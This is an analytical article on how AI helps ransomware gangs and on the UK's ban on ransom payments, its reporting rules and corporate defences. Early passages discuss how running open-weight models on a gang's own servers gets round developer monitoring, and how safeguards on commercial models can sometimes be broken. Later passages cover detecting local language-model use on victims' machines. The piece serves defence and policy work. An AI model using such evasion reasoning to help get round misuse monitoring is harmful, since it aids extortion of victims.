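Monitoring also fails when a gang runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines. TITAN says it already uses its own servers to analyse stolen files. Open-weight models help hackers as well, but reading email requires a less capable model than breaking into a well-defended network. Gangs can therefore read stolen email without the best commercial models with little loss, but they may still want those models for the hardest hacking.

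For this reason, developers might prevent more harm by concentrating on hacking, even if AI helped gangs more with pricing. Suppose AI adds $10 million to gangs' revenue through better pricing and $4 million through more break-ins. If safeguards can prevent 10% of the added revenue from pricing and 60% of that from break-ins, they save victims $1 million and $2.4 million respectively. Preventing break-ins also saves victims the cost of recovery.

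Nobody has measured those percentages. Murray and colleagues suggest adding to their model the chance that a criminal gets around the safeguards. They left it out in 2025 because determined criminals could use most of what AI models could do. Anthropic's published assessment of Fable 5, which SC Media quotes, is more optimistic and describes the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

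### Leaving less for a gang to find

Companies can make themselves harder to extort no matter which model a gang uses. If the pricing view is right, the most direct way is to keep fewer sensitive records. A gang can't threaten to publish an old email archive that the company has deleted. But a law firm needs its clients' files, and tax and employment rules require companies to keep many records for years.

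Keeping the cyber insurance policy off the network costs almost nothing, and it means a gang can't treat the insured sum as a minimum price. Hiding the financial accounts would probably achieve less, because gangs can usually base a demand on public revenue figures, as the Silent Ransom Group did.

Small firms have few defences against the theft itself. Murray and colleagues estimate that a criminal with administrator control of a small firm's network has a 90% chance of collecting its data. They cite a figure of only 17% for small businesses that encrypt their data, and note that such firms rarely have tools to detect copying.

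Carlini and colleagues point out that defences that watch for ransomware's rapid file changes may miss a criminal who only searches and copies files. They suggest software that detects attempts to search a computer for personal information, and monitoring for programs that run a language model on the victim's machine. If a gang can't run its model there, it has to send the documents elsewhere to read them, which takes longer and creates traffic that defenders can spot. They expect these measures only to slow the theft. Monitoring for language models would have little effect on a gang that already copies whole archives to its own servers.

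If extortion is limited by victims' reasons to pay, backups matter more than secrecy, at least when attackers encrypt data. But Murray and colleagues cite estimates that 58% of backups fail during recovery and that criminals succeed in 57% of their attempts to compromise backups. A company is in a much stronger position if it keeps a copy offline and practises restoring it. The offline copy also protects it against AI agents that search a network for backup servers.

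### Limits on ransom payments

A government can give victims a reason not to pay by making payment illegal. In January 2025 Britain's Home Office began consulting on a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, a system for preventing other payments, and compulsory reporting of attacks.

On 3 December 2026 the government said it would go ahead with the ban. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will cover schools, councils and hospitals as well as critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The government intends to put the ban into law through the National Security Bill. Most private companies will still be able to pay.

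The announcement omits the proposed payment prevention system, under which victims outside the ban would have told officials before paying and the government could have blocked payments that would break sanctions. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that victims will now have to disclose a payment only after making it. Paying a sanctioned criminal is already illegal, but Britain opened its first investigation into a suspected breach of its cyber sanctions only this year.

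A ban on payments makes sense if victims' reasons to pay limit what gangs can earn. If an organisation can't pay, a gang gains nothing from a better negotiator or a more damaging secret. The government also expects the ban to deter attacks, but that depends on criminals knowing whom it covers. The government will tell critical infrastructure operators that they are covered, but it won't publish the list. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, a government spokesperson didn't respond.

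Suppose a gang expects $80,000 on average from each British victim (an invented figure), and the ban covers a fifth of them. If the gang can't tell which ones, and those victims would have paid as much as the others, its expected payment falls to $64,000. That is still eight times the average price of administrator access, so the gang keeps attacking everyone. The ban has cut its revenue by 20% but has not protected hospitals and power stations from attack. If the gang can identify the covered victims beforehand, it expects nothing from them and has a reason to attack private companies instead.

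Hospitals and schools are easy to recognise, so the ban may protect them better than a little-known infrastructure operator. AI could make the ban more effective, because a gang that uses a model to profile victims cheaply could also use it to identify which ones are banned from paying. But experts have questioned whether a targeted ban would have much influence on criminals, who often attack whatever they can get into. Automated break-ins like the PaperCut campaign, which hit many schools, could make this problem worse.

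Criminals must also believe that victims will obey the law. The Gentlemen kept demanding money from a victim that said its country prohibited ransom payments.

In TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*, ransom negotiators at the security firm Sygnia warn that some gangs could respond to a ban with more aggressive or personal threats, and that attackers with political aims wouldn't care about one. One of the negotiators, Guy Segal, called a blanket refusal to pay "a privilege that governments can afford" and said it applies far less to businesses. Sygnia earns money from negotiations, so it has an interest in the matter, but the risk to hospitals is real. TechRepublic cites the attack on Synnovis, where a delayed blood test result contributed to a patient's death. A hospital that is barred from paying for a decryption key needs another way to restore its systems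 quickly, so a ban is much easier to defend for organisations with working backups.

### Reporting attacks

Medium and large organisations in Britain will have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a further report after 28 days. Officials originally wanted every victim to report. The reports give police and intelligence agencies information for investigations, and Security Minister Dan Jarvis admits that the government still lacks a full picture of ransomware in the country. Reporting doesn't directly reduce the number of break-ins or the size of ransoms, so the case for it doesn't depend on how AI helps extortionists.

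Leaving out small firms spares them a burden. During the consultation, according to TechRepublic, the Home Office acknowledged that its proposals could disproportionately affect small businesses that can't afford specialist insurance or help with recovery. The government now plans to spend £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks. That spending would be most valuable if AI mainly lets gangs attack more of them.

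However, the exemption leaves a gap in the evidence. AI's savings on hacking, reading and bargaining matter most when ransoms are small, so a surge in extortion might appear first among firms that don't have to report it. The government will encourage them to report voluntarily, as just over 300 businesses did in the past year.
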